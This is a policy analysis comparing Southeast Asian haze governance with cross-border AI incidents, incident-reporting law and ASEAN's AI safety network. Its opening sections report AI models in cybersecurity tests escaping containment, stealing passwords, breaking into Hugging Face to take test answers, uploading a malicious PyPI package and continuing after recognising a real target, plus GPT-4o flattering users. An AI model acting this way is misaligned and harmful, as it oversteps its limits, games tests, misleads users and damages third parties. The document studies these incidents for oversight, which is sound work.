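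OpenAI (2026) was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual refusals reduced. The test ran on a closed network connected to the outside only through a program for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and used stolen passwords and more unknown flaws to take the answers from its main database. They also got into four accounts on four other services.

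Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company running the tests had left a connection open.

In the most serious incident, a model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. It continued even after identifying the company as real in its written reasoning. Another model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

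The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped the attack on the company, but they needed OpenAI to tell them where it had come from.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to act as intended. That distinction matters for deciding what to repair, but an affected government relying on the no-harm principle would ask whether the United States had taken reasonable care that companies on its territory kept such tests contained. Anthropic did not name the three organisations or their countries, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these attacks crossed a border. But the models picked targets by name, by what they might contain or by how easy they were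 to enter, so a company in Jakarta could have been a target as easily as one in Texas.

Two members of the US Congress responded on 23 July with a bill that would let the government order developers to shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the bill's reporting duty excludes events during structured testing, which is where all these incidents happened. Officials could therefore remain unaware of a similar attack and not order a shutdown.

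### A fault in one widely used model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, in most countries. Users quickly noticed and posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's own tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The number of people the update left worse off is hard to estimate, because people who take bad advice from a chatbot rarely report it.

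This is a mild example of a fault that could do much more damage. A bank in Jakarta and a hospital in Manila that use the same model can make the same mistake on the same morning. A warning came from outside AI in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines on several continents cancelled flights. Anthropic's PyPI incident was similar on a tiny scale, as the model entered the systems of a security company that it had not chosen but that happened to run the package.

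Neighbours can help one another with haze because they do not all have fires at once. Malaysia, for example, could offer Indonesia aircraft in 2026. If every government in the region is dealing with the same AI failure, none will have much help to spare. The company that can fix the model is probably in California.

### How each harm compares with haze

| Harm | Can outsiders see it? | Can they prove the source? | Does the source state suffer? | Can that state stop it? | When does it come? |
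|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | Yes, from satellites | The fire, usually; the culprit, rarely without a site visit | Yes, most of all | Slowly, by keeping peat wet and policing land | Dry season, worst in El Niño years |
| Scam compounds | The buildings, yes; the frauds, only in part | The site, often; the owners, with difficulty | Somewhat, but most money comes from abroad | Yes, though gangs may move | All year |
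| Deepfakes | Yes, if someone posts them publicly | The tool, sometimes; the user, often only with company records | Often | Yes for a hosted tool, hardly for a copied one | Sudden bursts |
| Escaped agents | Sometimes the victim, sometimes only the developer | Mainly from the developer's records | Yes, its own companies are exposed | It can regulate tests, but may learn too late | Without warning |
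| Fault in a shared model | The symptoms, yes; the cause, mostly not | Usually, once users compare notes | Yes, along with everyone else | Yes, if the developer hosts the model | Without warning, in many countries at once |

The most important difference between escaped agents and smoke is that escaped agents are harder to detect from outside. Indonesia cannot hide its fires from satellites, and Singapore has always known about them, even though it has spent more than a decade asking Indonesia for concession maps. No comparable system monitors a developer's test network. The only evidence of the April break-in was in records held by the company and its testing partner, which might never have checked them if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident.

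AI harms are also harder to prepare for than haze. Forecasters warned of the 2026 haze in June, about three months before Singapore's air became unhealthy. A break-in by an AI agent or a faulty update comes without such warning, so governments would have to agree in advance on whom to call and what to ask. The haze regime is a discouraging precedent, since even decades of predictable dry seasons did not lead its members to open their coordinating centre.

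Most of the leading developers are also outside the region. *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), an opinion article by Zenobia Chan in The Straits Times, notes that the debate on frontier models, the most capable ones, centres on releases by American and Chinese companies. Indonesia has to meet its neighbours every year at ASEAN's haze meetings, but the United States and China have no similar obligation over AI. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) argues that the United States, China and Europe largely shape the rules because they have most of the computing power, talent and finance.

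The great powers may also settle the matter between themselves. Phar and Li (2026) warn in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would manage crises between those two without protecting Southeast Asia from the collateral damage. That seems broadly right, because a hotline might stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for the other's attack, but neither would have to tell Manila that a Philippine company had been the victim.

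Open-weight models are another problem with no good counterpart in haze. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download the model and run it privately. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but neither it nor its government can recall the copies. Heavy rain eventually puts out a peat fire, while a downloaded model will work for as long as someone keeps the file. The developer also has no record of what people do with a private copy, as with the models that the Chinese operators ran themselves.

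This is a reason to test models carefully before release, but only in some cases a reason not to release them. Hugging Face used its own open models to reconstruct the attack on its systems. Countries without a leading developer also have an obvious reason to want a model that no foreign company can switch off.

### Where the comparison holds

Haze and the more serious AI harms have similar economics. A plantation company saves money by burning, while people downwind get sick. A scam gang takes all its profit from its victims. A legitimate AI developer's position is similar to the plantation's but much milder, because it gains from testing and releasing models quickly while outsiders bear part of the risk. OpenAI said the controls it added after the Hugging Face break-in came "at the cost of research velocity". A company competing closely with others has a reason to delay such controls until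 something goes wrong.

Regulators are also weak in both cases. Indonesia's environment ministry had few staff in the provinces where the fires burned, and Chua and colleagues list limited capacity and poor cybersecurity among the problems Southeast Asian governments share in managing AI risks. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists could not easily check a foreign developer's account of an incident, even if the developer opened all its records.

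Scam compounds are the closest match to haze. They stand on land inside ASEAN member states, and outsiders can find many of them by satellite. The United Nations' *OHCHR / Scamming Operations Abuses* (2026) places nearly three quarters of the operations in the Mekong region, based on satellite images and reports from the ground. As with a burning concession, a satellite image can show where a compound is but not who owns it. Proof of ownership is in company records, bank accounts and the building itself, and the officials who could collect it may be protecting the owners. Such protection would closely resemble the patronage that Helena Varkkey found between plantation companies and Indonesian officials.

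The source state has less interest of its own in stopping scams than in stopping haze. Haze kills mostly Indonesians, whereas the compounds take most of their money from foreigners, and many of the workers they abuse are foreign too. But some of the affected states are more powerful than Singapore or Malaysia. China, South Korea and Taiwan reported the largest losses in the region, according to Tabla, and China has leverage over Cambodia that Singapore lacks over Indonesia. Chen's transfer to China suggests that this leverage can work for a single prominent suspect, though it has not emptied the compounds.

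The leading AI developers resemble the European power stations of the 1980s more than they resemble plantations. There are few of them, their owners are known, and their engineers can add controls at the source. A government with authority over them could therefore reduce the risk from hosted models more easily than Indonesia can keep its peat wet, but the Southeast Asian governments do not have that authority. And each time a developer publishes a capable model's weights, some of the risk passes from a few large developers to many small users, who are about as hard to supervise as farmers who clear land with fire.

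## Reporting AI incidents across borders

A government with no authority over a foreign AI developer can still limit the damage from an AI failure if somebody warns it in time. Once warned, a bank can change stolen passwords and a hospital can stop using a faulty model. In 2026 such warnings depended largely on the developers' goodwill. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI agent breaks out. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the British research centre GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent break-ins only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the developers.

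Some governments have laws on reporting AI incidents, but they wrote them mainly to inform their own officials. A government in Southeast Asia would usually have to learn of an incident some other way.

### What existing systems require

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has designed a common form for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The form covers both.

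Anyone may fill in the form. Only seven of its 29 items are mandatory, including a description, the severity and the type of harm. The country where the incident occurred and the names of the AI system and its developer are optional, so a government could read a valid report without learning that its own citizens were the victims. The OECD also runs a public monitor that any government can read, but it only collects incidents that have appeared in the news.

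The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties to report AI incidents through two articles. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider must report a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines as two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. Reports go to a national authority, which can investigate and require corrective measures, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

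Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but it will probably have little effect before December 2027. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these now start on 2 December 2027 for most uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the delay formally applies to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but those sections contain the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, and until they apply, Article 73 covers almost no systems.

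Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, matters more for break-ins by AI agents. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in days. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance on Article 73 that it wanted to align its reporting with the OECD's framework where possible.

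California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's narrow definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident that causes no harm qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York has adopted the same definition.

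Vietnam has the only comprehensive AI law in Southeast Asia. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must also report incidents promptly. Reports go through a national online portal, and the law leaves the detailed procedure to government decrees. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, but older systems have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 if they are used in healthcare, education or finance (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*).

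Vietnam was right to include users, because developers do not notice every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A hospital in Hanoi may notice that a model is misreading Vietnamese medical notes well before its American developer does.

| System | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What becomes public | What foreign governments receive |
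|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Anyone, to the OECD's monitor or a national scheme that uses the form | None | Entries in the monitor | Whatever is public |
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider, usually to a national authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | No general duty to publish reports | EU members share reports; outsiders may get some in confidence |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Provider, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | No general duty to publish reports | As above |
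| California | Developer, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Nothing beyond the summary |
| Vietnam | Developers, providers, deployers and users, to Vietnamese authorities | Promptly | No general duty to publish reports | Nothing required |

None of these systems requires anyone to warn a foreign government outside the EU. The AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with them. California may pass a report to the federal government, which could then tell an ally. So if an AI agent from California broke into a Malaysian company's computer systems, the EU might well learn of it before the Malaysian government did.

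### How the rules handled the break-ins of 2026

GovAI reports that OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, but Californian officials said it fell below their state's reporting threshold. Their view is understandable, since the models entered another company's database to steal test answers and nobody was hurt. SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to tell its home state about one of the most serious known escapes of an AI agent.

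European law is broader but less clear. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One problem is that the Act exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", an exemption that remains in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act also exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that one of these exemptions covers an agent that escaped during an internal test, although the victim's losses would be the same.

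The Act also does not say precisely how severe an incident must be to require a report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems after a public repository of software packages. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. By October the EU was looking into the break-ins at both OpenAI and Anthropic, in what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated as the first real test of the rules. The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

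A vague threshold gives companies room to avoid reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how American carmakers exploited unclear rules on safety defects by denying that the defects existed or had anything to do with safety. One carmaker later recalled its cars over the fault it had denied. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms. But a tight definition can leave out the incidents that actually happen, as SB 53 shows.

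Deadlines would not have helped with the earliest break-ins. Article 73 gives a provider 15 days from when it becomes aware of an incident, so the 15 days may never start for a developer that doesn't check its records. Anthropic's models first broke into an outside system in April 2026, but the company found out only when it reviewed its test records in July.

A fault in a widely used model might not trigger a report. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether the same failure in many places counts as one incident or many. When ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, the fault exposed hundreds of millions of people, but probably very few could have shown serious harm. Regulators who assess each case separately would see only minor complaints.

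### What Southeast Asia has

ASEAN's members already have a channel for part of this work. Each country has a computer emergency response team or similar agency that helps organisations respond to cyberattacks. Singapore has run a yearly drill for these teams since 2006, and in October 2024 ASEAN opened a regional team there to help them coordinate and share information. The regional team supports the national teams but has no authority over them.

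This arrangement suits non-interference well because teams can share technical details without anyone having to say which company or government was at fault. If an AI agent breaks into a company in Manila, the Philippine team can send its counterparts in Singapore and Hanoi the internet addresses the agent used and the software flaw it exploited, so that they can search their own networks. ASEAN has never had such a routine for sharing information about plantation companies.

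But the teams mostly learn of attacks from victims, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. The teams are also set up to handle attacks on computers, so a bad medical answer or a faked video may be outside their remit. No rule requires an American developer to contact them.

ASEAN AI Safe, the voluntary network that ASEAN (2025) announced in October 2025, could collect the incidents that the cyber teams do not handle. By early December 2026, however, it had not announced a system for reporting them. Chua and colleagues recommend that ASEAN harmonise its members' approaches instead of imposing identical rules. A shared form would be an easy way to start. ASEAN could adopt the OECD's form and make the fields for the country and the system's name mandatory. Each government would still decide which incidents to investigate.

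### Hotlines

After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, commentators debated an AI hotline between the United States and China. In mid-November, The Star's *Cold War lessons for the AI age* (2026) was still discussing what such a line "could" do, including helping to stop a nuclear attack. The obvious precedent is the direct link Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

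A hotline is useful only if governments have agreed which events to report and someone answers the call. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An AI hotline would need a similar list of events, such as an agent that has escaped and is attacking systems in the other country. Even with such a list, the other side may not answer. In August 2023, after a Chinese coastguard ship fired a water cannon at Philippine boats, officials in Manila tried for several hours to reach their Chinese counterparts on a hotline the two countries had agreed to set up that January.

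Phar and Li want ASEAN to build its own system, but a hotline connecting only ASEAN governments would link potential victims and leave out the developers. It might help governments recognise that several countries had the same problem, but to find the cause they would also need a contact at each large developer, and probably one in the American and Chinese governments. The cyber teams already have staff on call, so adding those contacts to their lists would be simpler than building a separate hotline.

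A hotline works better for a sudden crisis between two rivals than for steadily collecting small warnings. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare AI risk to disease. Governments have much more experience reporting outbreaks than AI failures, and many outbreaks start in states that would rather not report them.

### When would a state report?

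A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates the choice. A state that reports an incident receives help worth *A* and suffers blame that costs *B*. If it stays silent, others discover the incident with probability *p*, and it then suffers the same blame plus a penalty *L* for hiding it. Reporting is worth *A* − *B*, while silence costs *p*(*B* + *L*) on average. The state therefore reports if

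*A* + *pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

If a state gains 1 from help, loses 10 from blame and loses 5 from the penalty, it reports only if the chance of discovery is above 0.6.

With haze, the chance of detection, *p*, is close to 1 because satellites detect most large fires. Indonesia loses 9 by reporting and would lose 15 by staying silent, so it is better off admitting that the fires exist. For a hidden fault in an AI model, *p* might be 0.1. A government would still lose 9 by reporting the fault but only 1.5 on average by staying silent, so it would not report if it considered only these losses.

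The model may also explain why Indonesia discusses its fires but withholds its concession maps. Outsiders can see the smoke, but they cannot easily find out what the maps would show about the officials who issued the permits. Even for the fires, a high *p* does not guarantee a full report. In November 2026, Indonesia's official figure for burned land was still its July total, less than a tenth of the area satellite analysts had mapped.

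Non-interference gives a state more reason to hide an incident because it keeps *L* small. If ASEAN members don't penalize a government for hiding one, *L* is little more than embarrassment. If *L* is zero, the state reports only if *p* is above 0.9.

The table shows how different changes would affect the threshold. In the rows with confidential reports, a state that reports an incident loses only 3 from blame, but a state that hides one still loses 15 if others discover it.

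| Change | Numbers | The state reports if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | Help 1, blame 10, penalty 5 | 0.60 |
| Heavier penalty for silence | Penalty rises to 20 | 0.30 |
| More help | Help rises to 6 | 0.27 |
| Confidential reports | Blame for a state that reports falls to 3 | 0.13 |
| Confidential reports and slightly more help | Blame 3, help 2 | 0.07 |

For the hidden fault, where *p* is 0.1, only the last combination is enough. Confidential reports would also be enough if better detection raised *p* to 0.2, above the threshold of 0.13. Without confidentiality, *p* would have to exceed 0.6. These thresholds depend on the numbers chosen, but several modest changes together will often do more than one large change.

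The model leaves out other reasons for reporting. Some officials report because they think it is right, and a government that expects to need its neighbours' warnings has a reason to give its own. The model also assumes that the state knows about the incident. Indonesia can hardly miss a fire that covers thousands of hectares, but the American government had no obvious way to learn of the April break-in before Anthropic did.

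### Reducing the blame

Aviation has the best-known system of confidential reports. Since the 1970s, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA runs the system because the agency has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports and, with some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use them against the people who wrote them. Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than two million reports and has revealed hazards not found through any other source.

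Most of the incidents that a reporting system can help people learn from are near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 per cent of safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. AI developers would not have to report most near misses under SB 53 or the EU's definition of a serious incident. Reports of them would still help other developers, who may be running similar tests with the same weakness.

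The aviation model does not always work in other industries. An American railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some later left because they thought it did little. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because they compete intensely and already share little about their models. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that companies may fear a reputation for building unsafe agents, though confidentiality could ease that fear, and that attackers could flood a reporting system with false reports.

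Recent events suggest that the fear of being first to report matters a lot. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, other AI companies disclosed their own worrying incidents, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). In the model's terms, OpenAI's disclosure probably reduced the blame that the companies reporting after it would face. It also gave outsiders a reason to look for other incidents, which raised the chance of discovery.

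The rules on air accidents are a better precedent for reporting between states than NASA's system. Under the 1944 convention on civil aviation and its annexes, the state where an airliner crashes must notify the states where its maker and operator are based. Those states can send investigators and must provide relevant information if asked. The investigation's stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

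Indonesia follows these rules even though they bring foreign officials into its investigations. When a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, American investigators and Boeing staff joined the inquiry, and Singapore sent specialists to help find the flight recorders. Indonesia had agreed to such procedures long before the crash, and other countries must follow them too. Indonesia also needed Boeing's data to find out what had gone wrong. But it was mainly the affected state, so its cooperation does not show that it would let foreign investigators onto a burned concession.

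After an AI incident, Southeast Asian governments would usually be in the position Indonesia was in after the crash. An agreement modelled on the aviation rules would entitle the affected state to ask the developer's home government for the relevant logs, without anyone having to find that government at fault. The United States and China would still have to agree to it, and they have less to gain from it than from the aviation rules, which protect their own citizens who fly on foreign airlines every day.

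Confidentiality can also leave the people at risk uninformed. A reporting body can reduce this problem by warning them of the danger without naming whose AI was involved. A company that uses a vulnerable program needs to know about the flaw and how to fix it, but rarely needs to know whose AI agent found it. Victims who want compensation do need the name, so a confidential system cannot replace the courts.

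### Getting reports from companies

Governments that will not penalize one another can still penalize companies, as Singapore did with its haze law. A foreign ministry can accept this more easily than an accusation against its state. A developer also has the logs, so it usually knows more about an incident than its government does.

The penalty has to be large when discovery is unlikely. With the same invented numbers and a 0.1 chance of discovery, *L* would have to exceed 80 before a company preferred to report. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and the law defines a large developer as one whose group has annual revenue above $500 million. The fine alone will not persuade such a company to report something embarrassing, but fear of lawsuits and angry customers might.

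There is some evidence that compulsory reporting changes what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a study by Aniket Kesari, who found that consumers complained of identity theft about 10 per cent less often where American states made companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general. He also found that where states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report cases in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by about 13 per cent.

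Contracts can also require incident reporting, without a new law. Kashyap suggests that banks and hospitals require their AI suppliers to report incidents to them by a fixed deadline and to cooperate with the local regulator's inspections. A bank in Jakarta could insist on these terms today, but a small clinic probably could not. A company that has never bought the developer's product has no contract to rely on, yet it can still be at risk, as Hugging Face was regardless of whether it was OpenAI's customer.

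Pooled statistics are easier for everyone to accept. From 2027 California will publish a yearly summary without names, and ASEAN could combine its members' totals in the same way. Governments would learn which kinds of incident were becoming more common and could budget for them. But a yearly total comes too late to warn anyone. Removing names also gives little protection when only a handful of companies build the most capable models, since a reader can often guess which one a summary describes.

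### Discovering incidents independently

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, show how independent detection can work without inspections. A government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency. The regulations set no fines for failing to notify. Governments revised them in 2005, two years after China was slow to report SARS, a deadly respiratory disease.

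Since that revision, the WHO can follow up reports from journalists, doctors or websites without waiting for a government to report an outbreak. It can ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, the WHO may tell other states what it knows. The government keeps control of its territory, but it cannot count on hiding an outbreak by not reporting it.

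Covid-19 showed both the value and the limits of this method. On 31 December 2019 the WHO noticed a public statement by health officials in Wuhan about cases of pneumonia. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January. Independent detection thus let other countries learn of the outbreak within days. But the most important details stayed with Chinese doctors and officials, and China did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. Satellite monitoring of fires has a similar limit, since it can locate a fire but not identify who owns the land.

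An AI body with similar powers could collect reports from victims, security companies and researchers, then ask a developer or its home government to verify them within a day. ASEAN AI Safe or the regional cyber team could do this without a treaty, although nobody would have to reply. Such a process would have been useful in July 2026, when Hugging Face had thousands of records of an attack but did not know whose model was responsible. It would help less with break-ins that victims never noticed, because somebody would have to examine the developer's logs to find them.

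### Rewarding reports

Countries that report outbreaks honestly often suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists announced a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations discourage restrictions that go further than the risk requires, but the WHO cannot stop governments from imposing them. South Africa complained that it was being punished for being good at detecting variants. It had reported the variant anyway, perhaps partly because laboratories elsewhere were finding it too and secrecy would not have lasted.

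A state that sees no benefit in sharing information may withhold it to bargain for something in return, even when this endangers others. Indonesia did this in 2007, when it stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO's laboratories. Its health minister objected that foreign companies would use the samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After four years of negotiation, governments adopted a framework under which vaccine makers help pay for the network that supplies the samples and set aside some of their products for countries in need.

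ASEAN could apply this lesson to its own members by rewarding governments that report AI incidents promptly. They might get specialists from Singapore, help with the investigation and early access to other members' warnings. This would be valuable to smaller states with few AI experts, but it would do little to persuade the United States or China, which have more specialists than ASEAN could offer. Developers might respond better to a different reward, such as a lower fine for incidents they report before anyone else discovers them.

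### Why good reporting did not stop the fires

Haze is among the most thoroughly reported cross-border harms, yet in 2026 Indonesia had its worst fires in 11 years. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that reporting achieves very little.

Reports did help people protect themselves. With a day's warning of haze, a school can cancel sports and a person with asthma can buy masks and stay indoors. But warnings don't keep peat wet or stop plantations from burning it. Similarly, governments have known for years where many scam compounds are, and the gangs still operate.

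A warning about a software flaw can achieve more than a warning about haze, because a mask only reduces the amount of smoke a person breathes, while a company that repairs a flaw an AI agent has exploited can block that line of attack completely. When the flaw is in a model that the developer hosts itself, one user's report can lead to a correction for all users, but the developer cannot correct copies of an open-weight model.

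Even then, someone has to act on the report. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the American regulator warned airlines about the faulty sensor readings that had contributed to it. Boeing had not yet changed the aircraft's software when another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months later, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the American regulator let it fly again only after Boeing had made the change. An ASEAN government that received a similar report about an American AI model could suspend the model's use at home, but it could not make the developer change it for everyone.

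## AI safety commitments among Southeast Asian states

ASEAN's members have made several commitments on AI since 2024, none of them legally binding. Most concern how organisations in the region should use AI, whereas the break-ins of 2026 came from tests by American developers. ASEAN's work on haze also began with plans and declarations, and a treaty followed seven years after the first cooperation plan.

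### The guides and the roadmap

ASEAN's digital ministers released a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. According to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World, it is for organisations that want to design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI for commercial, non-military purposes. *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (Trajano, 2025) lists its principles as transparency, fairness, security, reliability, privacy, accountability and human centricity. Under the guide, organisations should match the amount of human control to the risk. For example, a bank might let software approve small loans alone but have an employee review every refusal.

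The guide focused on traditional AI and left out generative systems such as ChatGPT, which had been public for more than a year by then. The ministers addressed these systems in January 2025 with an expanded guide on generative AI. It borrows much of its structure from a framework Singapore published in 2024, and it recommends incident reporting and independent testing. ASEAN also has a roadmap for responsible AI through 2030, which Modern Diplomacy dates to March 2025. The roadmap suggests how members can put the guides into practice.

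None of these documents obliges a government to ban, test or report anything. In Hanoi in January 2026, ASEAN's digital ministers noted recommendations from an AI project that ASEAN's technology fund had supported. According to the ministers' joint statement, the recommendations are "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", and each member can select the actions that suit its priorities and readiness (ASEAN, 2026). A government could therefore select very few actions and still be within the guidance.

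### What ASEAN AI Safe can do

ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had made the network one of its "Priority Economic Deliverables", according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025).

The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together and support national and regional safeguards. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary written for civil society groups, describes it as voluntary, non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty. The leaders founded the network without settling its operating rules or a "sustainable funding model", which they left to the digital ministers. ASEAN's charter makes consensus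 the basic rule for decisions, so any one government could hold up those arrangements.

The declaration also names civil society as a partner, which may prove useful. Environmental groups and research institutes put fires and concession boundaries on one public map while governments were still arguing over whether to share the data. Independent researchers could do similar work on AI if the network published its findings.

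In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister said the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). The ministers' joint statement gives no budget for the secretariat. Outside funding is possible, since the statement mentions plans for the World Bank to work with the network, and Japan and South Korea both want closer cooperation with ASEAN on safe AI.

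Little of the secretariat's work during the rest of 2026 became public. In July, ASEAN's secretary-general told a conference in China that the network was "a crucial step toward institutionalising AI safety" (ASEAN, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026). He had used the same phrase eleven months earlier, when the declaration was still a draft (Kao, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, 2025). The repetition suggests he had few results to announce, though a new office may spend its first year hiring staff and agreeing on procedures.

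### The declaration and the haze agreement compared

| | Haze agreement | ASEAN AI Safe declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on the source state | Start action against fires immediately and pass laws to prevent them | No legal duty; encourages members to follow regional principles |
| Monitoring | Each state monitors its own fires and sends data to the haze coordinating centre | Members share knowledge and research if they wish |
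| Information requests | The source state must respond promptly | A member may ask, but no other member has to answer |
| Assistance | Foreign crews need consent; a state must answer offers promptly | Training and shared expertise |
| Disputes | Consultation or negotiation | No binding terms to dispute |
| Money | A fund with voluntary contributions | Left to the digital ministers |
| Start | After six ratifications | On adoption |

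Suppose a company in Jakarta sells a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice to patients in Malaysia. Under the declaration, Malaysia can ask Indonesia for information about the fault, but Indonesia can ignore the request without breaking any promise. If a treaty like the haze agreement covered AI, Indonesia would breach the treaty by ignoring the request.

The AI declaration starts out weaker than the haze agreement did. But the difference is smaller than it appears in the table, because Malaysia had a treaty right to information about fires and still could not get enough to support a law.

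### What soft law gains

The main advantage of the ASEAN AI Safe network is speed. Within three months of the leaders' declaration, it had the ministers' endorsement and a host city. By contrast, the agreement on the haze coordinating centre, signed five months before that declaration, still needed ratifications in mid-November 2026. The network did not need parliamentary approval, so no parliament could keep its country out for a decade, as Indonesia's did with the haze treaty. The ministers can also change the network's work without amending a treaty. At their next meeting, in Brunei in January 2027, they could ask it to collect reports of AI incidents.

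ASEAN already has useful bodies for regional monitoring and information sharing. The ASEAN Specialised Meteorological Centre was monitoring fires by 1995, seven years before governments signed the haze agreement. According to a ministerial statement, all ten countries then in ASEAN had joined the regional cyber team's information-sharing platform by May 2025, seven months after the team opened.

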